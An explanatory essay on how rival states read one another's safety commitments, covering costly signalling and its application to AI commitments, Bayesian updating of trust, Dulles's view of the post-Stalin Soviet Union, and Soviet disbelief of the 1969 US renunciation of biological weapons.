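# How rivals read each other's safety commitments and intentions

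## What it means to read a rival's intentions

States and companies that compete over a dangerous technology sometimes promise to limit it. During the Cold War, states made such promises about nuclear and biological weapons. Since 2018, governments and AI developers have made similar promises about artificial intelligence, for example to test a system before releasing it or to keep a human in charge of decisions to use force. A safety commitment is a public promise to limit, delay, test or disclose a dangerous activity, whether or not it is legally enforceable. Its effect depends partly on how rivals read it. A reading is an actor's judgement of what a rival intends and whether the rival will keep its commitments. A misperception is a gap between that judgement and what the rival intends or does.

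### Why intentions have to be inferred

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, defined a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies. Nobody can observe intentions directly under this definition, because most of the contingencies never arise, and the state may have no worked-out plan for them or may not know what it would do. Capabilities are easier to observe. Observers with satellites or inspectors can often count a rival's existing warships and missile silos, but the count only establishes the limits of what the rival could do. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, accordingly treated errors about capabilities and intentions as different forms of misperception that can lead to war in different ways.

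A capability sometimes gives a clue to its purpose, as a fixed coastal gun suggests defense. AI offers fewer such clues. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots, make it easy to convert a civilian system to military use, so other states can infer little about why a state decided to build such a model.

Conduct is ambiguous too. Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. Behaviour alone does not settle which, and governments may only find out from archives decades later. When North Korea attacked the South in 1950, Western leaders took the invasion as evidence that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Later research in Soviet documents indicates that he approved it only because he was convinced that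 the United States would not resist. A rival who runs high risks calls for a different policy from one who acts only when he expects no resistance, but the invasion would have looked the same in either case.

Even a correct reading of a rival's intentions can go out of date, because leaders can change their minds and cannot bind their successors. Formal signalling theory assumes that a state has a fixed "type", such as restrained or aggressive, which it knows and its rivals do not. But a state's type can change, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the type shift problem. A rival may believe that a government is benign now and still doubt that it will stay benign once it has overwhelming power.

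### The cost of each error

An actor that is too suspicious of a rival buys arms it does not need, gives up gains from cooperation and may provoke the hostility it feared, while one that is too trusting leaves itself open to exploitation. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates both errors with France and Britain between the world wars. In the 1920s, France demanded a high degree of security, kept a large army and quickly countered German assertiveness, which may have helped set off a spiral of hostility. The British believed that misunderstanding had done much to cause the First World War, and were inclined to see Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, which Hitler's Germany was not.

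The security dilemma makes the choice hard, because many of the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Householders can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours, but Britain could not protect its shipping lanes without a fleet large enough to raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. German trade and colonies were therefore vulnerable to Britain in any quarrel, whatever London intended.

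The dilemma does the most harm when the people in it do not notice it. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". On that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was proof of aggressive plans. Acheson did not allow for the possibility that the Soviet Union might object out of fear. By the late 1970s, Jervis reports, most American decision makers accepted that such fear was at least possible.

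Rivals who recognise that they are in a security dilemma cannot always escape it. Jervis's 2001 essay describes a "deep" version in which both sides would gladly settle for mutual safety but cannot reach it, for instance because each feels secure only with the larger army. Such a rival may have wholly defensive motives and still be as hard to conciliate as an aggressor, so reading its motives correctly solves only part of the problem.

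In 1968 Jervis proposed that decision makers tend overall to see other states as more hostile than they are. He thought this was partly because some officials regard suspicion as their job, and partly because people who know they mean no harm find it hard to believe that anyone fears them. He drew this hypothesis from historical cases but did not count them, and he added that a leader who corrected for the tendency would not necessarily be better off. If misplaced trust would do far more damage than needless suspicion, some excess suspicion may be worthwhile.

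### Expectation and desire

Jervis's general theory starts from the claim that actors tend to perceive what they expect. They fit new information into their existing theories, which also affect what they notice. He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman used playing cards with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. Subjects had to look longer to identify these than ordinary cards, and some at first mistook them for ordinary ones. After correctly identifying one reversed card, subjects recognised the next much faster.

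Errors of this kind are unmotivated, meaning that the reader gains nothing from the mistake and is only applying a theory that has worked before. After 1871 Bismarck's main aim was to preserve the status quo, yet for at least ten years most European statesmen believed that he was planning aggression. Their image of him came from his earlier manoeuvres to prepare for war, and his manoeuvres to keep the peace looked similar.

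A motivated error serves some need of the person who makes it. Jervis thought the British appeasers were partly making this kind of error, to the extent that their fear of war affected how they saw Hitler. He also warned about organisations that stake their future on one image of an opponent. The CIA, he thought, had reason to keep seeing the world as one in which espionage mattered. Overall, he thought desires influenced perception less than expectations did. In the 1960s, for example, the United States wanted to believe that North Vietnam was ready to negotiate, but it interpreted ambiguous evidence as showing the opposite because that was what it expected.

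Conveniently aligned beliefs can help distinguish motivated errors from unmotivated ones. In the winter of 1939, the Finns who thought granting the Soviet Union a military base would be disastrous also thought Moscow would drop the demand if Finland stood firm. Those who thought the concession harmless believed Moscow would fight for it. How much a base matters and how hard the other side will press for it are largely separate questions, so when everyone's answers align this conveniently, the wish to avoid a painful choice has probably influenced them. The distinction matters for anyone hoping to change a reading, because better evidence may correct an unmotivated error but leave a motivated one, and the interest behind it, in place.

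Even a good reader brings preconceptions to each event. No theory accounts for every fact, and somebody who gave up a well-supported view at the first anomaly would never hold one for long. "Too little rigidity can be as bad as too much," Jervis wrote. He observed that Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted each new fact to his existing beliefs just as Chamberlain did. Still, he judged that people err more often by closing their minds too early than by keeping them too open. His 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* develops the theory at length. According to a review on The Cove, an Australian Army website, one of its main points is that people do not ordinarily examine their basic beliefs until they face shocks and unpleasant choices.

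### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government's announcement of its good faith gives a rival little evidence of commitment, because a government with bad intentions would make the same announcement. Statements like this, which require no sacrifice, are called cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that requires too much sacrifice for an insincere actor to imitate.

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) expanded these to four, based on when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four kinds to AI. The table lists each kind with an example from the brief, and the last column gives results from Quek's experiments.

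| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example from CSET | Credibility at cost 0, 2 and 10 in Quek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only a sender that breaks its word pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Instalment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
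| Reducible | At once | Yes: a sender that keeps its word can recover some of it | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Quek gave 1,707 American adults a story in which one country threatens another with war over a piece of territory. Each respondent learned that the threat carried one kind of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry it out. For three of the four kinds, a small cost made the threat no more credible than no cost. One explanation is that people take a small cost as a sign of weak resolve. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both levels. Even a large instalment cost did not raise credibility significantly, perhaps because people discount future costs. The experiments measured whether observers believe a threat in an artificial setting with no history between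 the two countries, so the results may not apply to a promise of restraint between old enemies.

Patell and Guest give a reason to expect that it will. They imagine that the United States is about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI and wants to convince its rivals that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival. A restrained America would give up a lot to prevent a pre-emptive attack in the meantime. An aggressive America would give up at least as much, since it stands to gain domination as well as peace. Rivals therefore can't use sunk or instalment costs, however large, to tell the two apart. Tied hands work only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the gains from breaking it, and a state that powerful might care little for its reputation. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets that a state places in escrow and forfeits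 if it breaks its word, though they doubt that anyone could make the stakes large enough. This is their hardest case, and much weaker reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack if rivals are unsure that such an advantage is possible.

### How far one act should move a reading

What counts, then, is how much likelier an act is from a sincere rival than from an insincere one. That figure is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what to do with it:

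odds of sincerity after the act = odds of sincerity before the act × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.20 probability that a rival is sincere, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rival then issues a reassuring statement. Sincere rivals would do this with probability 0.9 and insincere ones with probability 0.6, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them to 0.375, and the probability of sincerity rises to about 0.27. Now suppose the rival instead gives up something valuable, such as a weapons plant that it dismantles under inspection. Sincere rivals would do this with probability 0.7 and insincere ones with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 7, so the odds rise to 1.75 and the probability to about 0.64.

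A rival's failure to make a statement or take a costly step is also evidence. With the same figures, the probability that the rival is sincere falls from 0.20 to about 0.06 if it makes no statement, and to about 0.08 if it takes no costly step. A missing statement lowers the probability slightly more because nearly every sincere rival would have made one.

A more suspicious observer starts with a probability of 0.01. The same costly act raises it only to about 0.07, a second to about 0.33 and a third to about 0.78. The calculation assumes that the three acts are independent. If one budget crisis forced all three, the second and third add little evidence beyond the first.

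A 0.78 probability that a rival is sincere may still not justify trust. Suppose that trusting an insincere rival does nine times as much harm as distrusting a sincere one. If p is the probability of sincerity, the expected harm is 9(1 − p) from trust and p from distrust, so trust is the better policy only when p is above 0.9. Below that point it makes sense to hedge, that is, to take precautions in case the rival proves hostile. A government may therefore keep arming even after its estimate of p has risen, so an outsider cannot conclude from continued arming that the estimate has not changed.

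### Slow readings and fixed ones

After one costly act, the suspicious observer still thinks it about 93 per cent likely that the rival is insincere, and may look immovable from outside. Yet this observer has given the act its full weight, and changes its view slowly because it began with a low probability that the rival was sincere. Two more such acts would lead it to conclude that the rival is probably sincere. A fixed reading is one that no behaviour of the rival would change. Its holder treats every likelihood ratio as 1, which means judging each act equally likely from a sincere or an insincere rival. An insincere rival, on this view, might have dismantled the plant to lull its enemies or because it could no longer afford it. An observer who starts at 0.01 and reasons this way stays at 0.01 however many costly acts follow. Ole Holsti's "inherent bad faith model" describes the form of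 fixed reading in which a rival's conciliatory acts count as weakness or trickery. A starting probability of exactly zero has the same effect, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero.

Some likelihood ratios really are 1, or close to it. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway and took the course as confirmation of their expectation that the Germans meant to break out into the Atlantic. Ships on their way to invade Norway would at first have followed the same course, so the sighting was consistent with both plans. Jervis used the episode to illustrate the general failing of counting evidence for one's own theory when it fits a rival theory equally well. Discounting a particular act can therefore be sound judgement. A reading is fixed when its holder discounts every act, including those that would have seriously damaged an insincere rival's interests.

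People's reading of a rival can also become fixed gradually. Jervis suspected that contrary facts change an observer's mind less when they arrive one at a time than when they arrive together. He thought the observer can explain each one away or make a small exception for it, and so keep the established image. Under Bayes' rule, three independent acts have the same combined effect whether they come together or a year apart. As one safeguard, Jervis proposed that decision makers work out, before events occur, what evidence would count for and against their theories.

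## John Foster Dulles and the Soviet Union, 1953–1959

John Foster Dulles became US Secretary of State in January 1953, six weeks before Stalin died, and held the post until illness forced him to resign in April 1959. In office, he had to judge whether Stalin's successors had the same aims as Stalin. *U.S. Leadership Perceptions of the Soviet Problem Since 1945* (Van Oudenaren, 1982) recounts that in the first years after the Second World War, Dulles compared Stalin's book *Problems of Leninism* with *Mein Kampf* and warned that Western statesmen were again ignoring an aggressive dictator's published plan. An observer who relies on a rival's doctrine may see little reason to reconsider when the rival's conduct improves but its doctrine stays the same. The political scientist Ole Holsti made Dulles the standard example of his inherent bad faith model.

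### Soviet conduct after Stalin

Within two weeks of Stalin's death the new premier, Georgy Malenkov, declared that Moscow and Washington could settle any dispute peacefully. The Soviet government dropped its territorial claims on Turkey, and the Korean War ended in an armistice that July. American officials disagreed about this "peace initiative". Ullrich (2014), in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56*, quotes reactions ranging from "a series of cheap gifts" to "something that cannot be dismissed". President Eisenhower replied in April 1953 that he would judge the new leaders by their deeds, and he named several that would impress him, including a treaty restoring Austria's independence.

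Moscow had held up the Austrian State Treaty for years, while Soviet, American, British and French troops occupied the country. It gave way in the spring of 1955, and the four powers and Austria signed the treaty on 15 May. The occupying forces left by the autumn, and Austria declared itself permanently neutral. The Soviet Union gave up far more than a public promise would have required, since it could not recover its military position in Austria without an invasion. Eisenhower had asked for this step in advance. Dulles welcomed the treaty and attributed it to Western firmness, since West Germany had joined NATO a few days earlier despite Moscow's efforts to prevent it.

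The Soviet government announced a cut of 640,000 men in its armed forces in August 1955 and a further cut of 1.2 million in May 1956. No outside inspectors could check the numbers. Dulles thought the second cut reflected a need for workers in industry and farming. He told reporters that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs, implying that the cut could increase the danger.

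At the Soviet Communist Party's 20th Congress in February 1956, Nikita Khrushchev, by then the leading figure in Moscow, attacked Stalin's crimes and one-man rule in a closed session. He also dropped the doctrine that war with the capitalist states was inevitable, which was part of the theory Dulles had used as his guide. Many in Washington suspected a manoeuvre, and Ullrich titles the first part of his account of this reaction "Trojan Corpse". In public, Dulles said that discontent at home and failure abroad had forced the Soviet leaders, who had themselves served Stalin, to attack him.

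The treaty, the troop cuts and the speech were all things the United States wanted from the Soviet Union. Dulles attributed each one to pressure on the Soviet leaders and did not change his view of their aims.

### Holsti's study

Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, tried to establish whether this was a regular pattern or a few memorable remarks. He defined a belief system as a person's complete view of the world, and an image as the part of it that concerns one subject, such as a foreign country. He argued that decision makers act on their image of a situation, which their belief system helps to determine. He also cited a suggestion that many international conflicts are between distorted images of states rather than the states themselves.

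His evidence was Dulles's public statements as Secretary of State, in speeches, at press conferences and before committees of Congress. He scored them with a technique that breaks a text into simple statements about the thing being judged. *Evaluative Assertion Analysis*, which sets out the method, gives the example "People of good will denounce these Communist aggressors". A coder rewrites this as two assertions, that Communists are denounced by people of good will and that Communists are aggressors. The coder can replace the names with letters such as X, so that their own opinion of Communists does not affect the score. For each assertion, the coder then scores the linking words and the description from −3 to +3 and multiplies the two scores. "Are denounced by" might score −3 and "people of good will" +3, for a product of −9. "Are" might score +3 and "aggressors" −3, which also makes −9.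 The average over many assertions shows how favourable the speaker is, and comparing averages from successive periods shows whether the attitude changes.

Holsti used four separate scales to record Dulles's judgements: how hostile or friendly he thought Soviet policy was, how far he thought it was succeeding, how strong he thought the Soviet Union was, and a general evaluation from good to bad. The finding concerns how these scales moved in relation to one another, which a single overall score would have hidden.

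When Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and its policies as failing. His general evaluation of the Soviet Union was very low and had almost no relation to how hostile he thought its policy was. Holsti concluded that Dulles noticed conciliatory behaviour but attributed it to Soviet weakness and failure, so it never improved his opinion of the Soviet leaders.

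Later writers have taken more from the study than it establishes. A correlation between two of Dulles's opinions cannot show that either was mistaken. If Soviet leaders did make concessions when they were weak, an accurate observer's opinions would have shown the same correlation. The general evaluation is also an awkward measure of trust, because it mixes moral judgement with prediction. Someone who thinks one-party rule is wicked has no reason to think it less wicked after a troop cut, though the cut may well change his estimate of the risk of war. A score that is always close to the bottom of its scale also hardly varies, so it can show little correlation with anything.

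### How a concession becomes evidence of weakness

An observer who believes that a rival's hostility comes from its doctrine assumes that the hostility is constant. When the rival's conduct softens, the observer therefore attributes the change to a decline in the rival's strength or fortunes. The concession is taken as evidence that the rival is in difficulty, which suggests that pressure is working and should continue. If the rival's conduct hardens instead, the observer sees that as a direct expression of the doctrine, so neither change weakens the belief in constant hostility.

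Part of this inference is sound. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.10 that the rival's aims have changed, 0.30 that the rival is hostile but weak, and 0.60 that it is hostile and strong. A rival with changed aims would make a certain concession with probability 0.8, a weak hostile one with probability 0.7, and a strong hostile one with probability 0.1. After the concession, Bayes' rule raises the probability of hostile weakness from 0.30 to 0.60, so the observer is right to infer that the rival is probably weak. But the probability of changed aims also rises, from 0.10 to about 0.23. In his public explanations, Dulles made only the first of these revisions.

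If an observer is already sure that a hostile rival would be weak, a concession is little evidence that the rival's aims have changed. With a prior probability of 0.90 on hostile weakness and 0.10 on changed aims, the concession raises the probability of changed aims only to about 0.11. This reasoning depends on the claim of weakness, which the observer should support with evidence other than the concession. For the Soviet Union in the mid-1950s, that evidence was mixed. Khrushchev wanted soldiers for the civilian economy, and he thought nuclear weapons made a huge army less necessary. But the economy was growing, and in 1957 the country launched the first artificial satellite. The economic motive also did not rule out a change of aims, because a government planning to invade Western Europe would have had a use for 1.2 million soldiers even if its farms badly needed them.

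*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* finds a related habit in his public statements on the peace offensive after Stalin's death, Soviet disarmament efforts and "brinkmanship", his practice of going to the edge of war to make an opponent back down. An argument is self-sealing if its advocate can reinterpret any objection as support. The study traces Dulles's version to a tendency to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on factors beyond his control. This tendency adds a motive that Holsti's account does not need, because Dulles, as Secretary of State, could take credit for Soviet concessions if they came from American firmness but not if they came from a change of heart in Moscow.

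Others shared Dulles's belief that pressure would moderate the Soviet Union. The diplomat George Kennan had predicted in the 1940s that the Soviet Union would gradually mellow if it was denied successes abroad, and Van Oudenaren reports that Stalin's death and the thaw that followed encouraged American leaders to think he might be right. But Kennan thought the Soviet Union itself might change, whereas under the inherent bad faith model pressure can only produce a pause.

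### Whether Dulles changed his mind

Holsti relied on Dulles's public statements, which a Secretary of State makes for effect. In 1953–1955 Dulles was trying to persuade Western Europe to accept German rearmament and Congress to pay for alliances, and praising Soviet moderation would have helped with neither. American Heritage's *Which Way America Dulles Always Knew* observes that his speeches, especially the televised ones, made him look one-dimensional, fixed in opposition to "atheistic communism". However, it is hard for a speaker to stay consistent over six years and before different audiences without believing much of what he says, and Dulles had less control over his words in press conferences than in speeches.

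Ullrich used archives, including Dulles's papers and the records of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. His findings for the first three years support Holsti. Most policymakers rejected the signs of change until 1956. Domestic politics, allies and public opinion all played a part, but Ullrich thinks the main cause was an ingrained belief that the Soviet leaders were still Stalinists, bent on expansion and the destruction of the West. Some officials even thought de-Stalinisation increased the danger.

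In Ullrich's account, the 20th Party Congress then gave Eisenhower and Dulles enough evidence to question whether their rigid view was accurate or useful, and by the end of 1956 neither man still regarded the Soviet leaders as Stalinist. If that is right, Dulles did change his reading, though it took three years and an attack on Stalin by Stalin's own successors. Ullrich's chapter on the spring of 1956 is titled "Public Suspicions and Private Doubts", and a study of speeches would probably miss the difference between the two.

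The two findings may be compatible. Dulles could have stopped thinking of his opponents as Stalinists and still thought them bad, in which case Holsti's general evaluation would barely register the change. In one National Security Council discussion, a speaker, apparently Dulles, said that the Soviet Union's ultimate intentions were doubtless still bad. But he added that its behaviour had improved, that the United States might not want to prevent the improvement, and that the Soviets might eventually become more civilised. The speaker separated Soviet conduct from Soviet character, which is the split Holsti measured, but he also allowed that the character could change over time, which someone with a fixed view would not do.

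A study of Dulles alone also cannot show how much of the pattern was particular to him. *The "Inherent Bad Faith Model" Reconsidered* (1981), by Douglas Stuart and Harvey Starr, addresses this problem by comparing him with John Kennedy and Henry Kissinger, who dealt with the same adversary from high office. A split between conduct and character in all three men would suggest that the office or the adversary produced it, while a split in Dulles alone would suggest that it came from him. The conduct of the other two suggests that the office left some room for a different approach. Kennedy tried in 1963 to soften the American image of the Soviet Union, and Kissinger negotiated arms limits with Moscow in the 1970s. But both acted after the two countries had come close to nuclear war over Cuba, so they were responding to different evidence than Dulles had.

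Richter (1992), in *Perpetuating the Cold War*, puts more weight on domestic politics than on psychology. Once a government has used an image of the enemy to justify armies, ministries and budgets, those institutions resist any change to the image, and politicians can attack a leader who attempts one. Richter counts Kennedy's effort in 1963 as a failure, along with Malenkov's in 1953–1954 and, less certainly, Eisenhower's in 1959–1960. On this account, a Secretary of State might revise his private view but keep speaking as before, because the burden of proof lay on whoever challenged the image. Richter and Ullrich disagree about which cause mattered most. Ullrich studies these men in these years more closely, and fear of critics alone does not easily explain his evidence that their private view lagged until 1956.

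### Whether the distrust was reasonable

Events in late 1956 seemed to vindicate Dulles's suspicion. On 30 October, a week into an uprising in Hungary, Moscow said it was ready to discuss the presence of its troops there. On 4 November it sent in tanks and crushed the revolt. The Soviet statement of good intentions had proved worthless within a week, and anyone who had inferred from de-Stalinisation that the new leaders would not use force to keep an ally was seriously mistaken.

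Hungary was weaker evidence about Soviet aims towards the West. The Soviet Union would have invaded whether it meant to expand or only feared losing the buffer of states between itself and Germany, so the likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1. Dulles seems to have recognised that the Soviets might have such a fear. On 27 October, during the uprising, he said in a speech in Dallas that the United States did not see the countries of Eastern Europe as potential military allies. That reassurance would have been pointless if he thought Soviet conduct had nothing to do with Soviet security. If Ullrich is right that Dulles had given up his old image of the Soviet Union by the end of the year, the invasion did not restore it.

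The Berlin ultimatum threatened the West more directly. In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that American, British and French forces leave West Berlin within six months, or he would hand control of their access routes to East Germany. He had defensive reasons, since large numbers of East Germans were escaping through the city and Moscow feared a West Germany with nuclear weapons. But the leader who had denounced Stalin was still trying to change the status quo by threat, and that justified continued precautions whatever his motives. Dulles responded more flexibly than his reputation would suggest. He said Western convoys might deal with East German officials as agents of the Soviet Union, which alarmed the West German government. Khrushchev let the deadline pass in May 1959, the month Dulles died.

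Dulles was therefore right that Stalin's successors would use force to keep what they held and threats to get more. But he was wrong, at least until 1956, to treat them as Stalin's equivalents, and the error may have done harm. Richter argues that confrontational behaviour on one side strengthened the advocates of confrontation on the other, and the Stalin succession is one of his cases. Malenkov, who had offered talks in 1953, lost the premiership in February 1955. His domestic rivals removed him for their own reasons, and a warmer American response might not have saved him, but he had little to show them for his offer.

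## The American renunciation of biological weapons and Soviet disbelief, 1969–1992

Dulles accepted that the Soviet Union had made concessions and questioned only its reasons for making them. By contrast, when the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, many Soviet officials and scientists wrongly doubted that it had done so. Their own government then signed a treaty banning these weapons while secretly building the world's largest programme to make them.

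### The renunciation and the treaty

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced lethal biological weapons and limited American research to defensive measures such as immunisation. The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 while American and foreign journalists watched. Nixon turned over most of Fort Detrick, the programme's main research centre in Maryland, to the National Cancer Institute. About 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs, according to *Biohazard* (1999) by Ken Alibek and Handelman. *Biohazard* is the memoir of Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who fled to the United States in 1992.

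Nixon's advisers had told him that biological weapons were impractical, and protesters against the Vietnam War were picketing Fort Detrick. In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker suggests that officials also feared the weapons would spread. Secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale, and poorer countries might acquire them as a cheap answer to nuclear arms. By giving them up, Nixon could imply that they had little military use. If Tucker is right, Nixon's promise was sincere but gave a misleading impression of the weapons' value, and Soviet specialists who knew how well they worked had some reason to be puzzled.

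Britain, which had already ended its own programme, proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, prohibited members from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons but gave them no right to inspect one another. The United States thus lost a way to catch Soviet cheating and to show that it was keeping its own promise.

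### The Soviet expansion

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its offensive programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a new and supposedly civilian organisation where Alibek later became second in command. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across Biopreparat and several ministries. Some of the plants were kept ready for wartime production, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

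The documents behind the decision remain secret. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas relied heavily on interviews with former scientists and managers for their long history of the programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, acknowledges that even these managers lacked the clearance to learn how the top leaders reached their decisions. Accounts of those leaders' motives are therefore partly reconstructed.

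In Zilinskas's reconstruction, the Soviet biological weapons programme had stagnated by the late 1960s, and some officers wanted to close it because nuclear weapons seemed to make it unnecessary. Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, argued against closing it. Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering, where Soviet science had fallen far behind. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would pay for one weapon. Smirnov wanted to enlarge the programme. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told the doubters that the Americans had lied and had moved their weapons work to companies and universities.

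### Why the renunciation was hard to believe

"We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," Alibek writes. He was about nineteen when Nixon made it and joined the Soviet programme some years later, so he is describing the view he found there. His colleagues could point to an army medical unit that stayed at Fort Detrick to work on biological defence, grew each year and employed former weapons scientists. The CIA had also run a secret unit at the base since 1952, and some American experts alleged that the agency was still developing biological agents after 1969. Soviet readers could find such suspicions in American newspapers and congressional hearings.

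All of these facts, apart from the charge against the CIA, were consistent with an honest renunciation, but a false one would have looked much the same from Moscow. A country without biological weapons still needs vaccines against them, and former weapons scientists know the danger best. A government that was cheating would also keep a laboratory, call it defensive and staff it with experienced people. The Soviet Union used a similar cover for Biopreparat, and Alibek's colleagues assumed that the Americans were doing the same. Even the destruction of the stocks was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a government planning to engineer better agents could do without the old ones.

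A brief visit did little to show the Soviets whether the United States had really given up biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four to the former weapons buildings that the National Cancer Institute was taking over. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the rooms much as the army had left them. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

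Soviet observers also misread American openness. In 1970 a US Army journal published an article about weapons that might harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably took this as a sign of official policy, because such an article in a Soviet military journal would almost always have had official approval. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists at compulsory briefings that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists found this a crude appeal to patriotism.

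### False evidence from the United States

The most damaging evidence against the renunciation came from the American government. From 1965 the FBI and the army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was continuing a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of these messages only in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether American intelligence was being "a little too clever".

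A Soviet analyst had good reason to believe the double agent over Nixon. Any government would publicly deny having a forbidden programme, but a secret report of one was much more likely if the programme existed. The messages also arrived in 1969–1971, when, according to Zilinskas, the Soviet Union decided to expand its own programme, and ending the operation did not retract them.

The effect of the deceptive messages is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their suggestion that it may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with officials and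 senior scientists that the operation did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. These judgements are compatible if the messages influenced which weapons the Soviets built but not whether they built them. Leitenberg also observes that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made fifteen years before the earliest of them.

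The Soviet belief was accurate at first, because the American programme did exist in 1967. Zilinskas quotes Garthoff on a secret Soviet decree of August that year, which reviewed the evidence of a large American programme and called for matching preparations. Soviet officials who still held this view in 1972 had either failed to notice that the situation had changed or had reasons not to notice.

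### Sincere and convenient disbelief

Those who sincerely doubted the American renunciation mostly depended on others for their information. A scientist at Biopreparat heard the KGB's briefings, read the Soviet press and could not go to Maryland to check. Alibek's doubt seems to have been sincere, since he gave it up when he finally saw the American sites.

The belief was useful to the programme's managers whether or not it was true, because their budgets and careers depended on an American threat. Soviet propaganda also made claims that at least some officials must have known were false. From 1949 the Soviet government repeatedly accused the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in Korea, and Leitenberg says it fabricated all of these accusations.

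The beliefs of the most senior officials are harder to establish. Alibek came to think that they must have known the truth, because their excellent intelligence services had found no real evidence of an American programme. Zilinskas likewise thinks that the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, the military intelligence service, would have known from raw reports that the programme had ended. He adds that they may not have passed this on, and that the GRU often exaggerated American strength to help generals win funding. But some Soviet leaders may have been unsure, since a lack of evidence did not rule out a hidden programme. Western intelligence services, for example, did not learn the scale of the Soviet programme until 1989.

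The Soviets also had reasons for the programme that were unrelated to American actions. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought the weapons were meant for use against China, whose army could draw on a vast population. Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff also wanted a weapon that could kill Americans who had survived a nuclear war. A general who believed Nixon could still have wanted such a weapon, perhaps even more, since the United States would have been less prepared for it. Disbelief probably made the programme easier to defend, but the evidence does not show that the Soviets would have ended it if they had believed Nixon.

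### Washington and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military microbiology facility. Press reports in early 1980 described an explosion at a secret installation and about a thousand deaths, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents. American intelligence agencies reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979 and found possible corroboration. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

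American agencies agreed that the meat story was inadequate but disagreed about what to conclude. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret paper of 1980, reports an interagency committee's view that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department dissented, accepting that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks but thinking the evidence did not show that the facility was still producing them. Either an old stockpile or a working production line could leak, so the outbreak was stronger evidence that the accident involved such stocks than that production continued.

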